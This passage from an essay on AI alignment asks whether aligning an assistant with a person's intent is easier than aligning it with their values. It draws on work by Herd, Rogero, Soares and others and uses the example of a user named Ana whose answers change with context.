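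Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on users played by a language model, which they had given the true intent. They made the test harder by giving the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers. But their results show only how well an assistant can discover an intent that is already definite, not whether a real, hungry person's answer expresses such an intent.

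In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot explained with each question which features of the task the person should pay attention to. In a user study, the explanations significantly improved how well the robot recovered the person's reward function. But whoever writes the explanation influences which aspect of the person the answer reflects, just as whoever words Ana's rating screen does.

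The assistant could ask Ana whether to follow what she says at breakfast or what she says when she is hungry. If she gives the same answer at both times, the assistant can act on it without deciding which of her answers has more authority. Asking can therefore save the developers a great deal of work. But she might favor her breakfast instructions when asked at breakfast and her later ones when asked while hungry, and then the developers would still need another way to decide which answer to follow.

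### No advantage, a smaller one, or one for limited tasks

Rogero draws the most pessimistic conclusion. He thinks aligning an AI with its developers' intent either amounts to implementing their extrapolated volition or fails. To resolve ambiguities, handle conflicting instructions and refuse requests that its developers would regret, the AI would need a good model of their deeper values. He also considers what the AI should do if a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel that carries its instructions. If it ignores the programmer, it must have some other way of knowing what the developers intend. If it obeys, it either can't recognize the hijacking or doesn't care much about the developers themselves.

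His post belongs to a sequence, *Against Muddling Through*, that criticizes plans to have AIs do most alignment research. We can reasonably demand a deep understanding of human values from an AI smart enough to do that research better than people, but ordering dinner requires much less. Banks also have to deal with impostors, and they manage fairly well with passwords and fraud checks.

Herd's reply to a similar criticism supports a more moderate conclusion, that the advantage is real but smaller than it first appeared. A commenter under his 2025 post argued that perfect instruction-following would require the AI to understand the principal's values perfectly. Another agreed that the problems of value learning come back, and gave the example of someone who keeps trying to quit smoking. An AI could treat either the smoking or the attempts to quit as the mistake. Herd accepts the first commenter's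 point, but argues that instruction-following tolerates more errors because the principal can say more and the AI can ask questions.

How much easier pointing at a person makes alignment depends on what makes alignment hard. Nate Soares, in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, holds that most of the problem is getting a powerful AI to aim at anything, rather than deciding what it should aim at. Suppose, to invent numbers, that aiming is 80 percent of the work and choosing a target is 20 percent. Halving the work of choosing would then reduce the total by only 10 percent. Juggins objects to treating the two parts separately, because some targets are easier to implement than others. If Herd is right that an instruction-following system could help find its own faults, choosing instruction-following as the target would also make aiming easier.

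A third possibility is that pointing at a person is easier only for limited tasks. Herd, responding to Rogero, agreed that aligning an AI with someone's long-term intent is "pretty much incoherent", because people have few long-term intentions. He had in mind only an AI that follows instructions as the person intended them. Ana has a definite intention when she asks for a table for two at eight, and she can check the result. But if she asks the assistant to look after her health for the next ten years, she has no intention about most of the decisions it will face. It would have to rely on her stable preferences, her bodily health or her idealized self, so someone would still have to choose among these standards.

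The evidence best supports this third conclusion, because intentions are most definite and easiest to check when tasks are limited. But Herd hopes to use instruction-following AI as a stepping stone to AI that shares human values, and "solve value alignment" is not a limited task. Unless people can divide it into steps small enough to check, the AI would need to understand more than the instruction expresses. When a commenter asked whether people could simply tell such a system to act autonomously and do the right thing, Herd replied that the question was how it would understand "the right thing".
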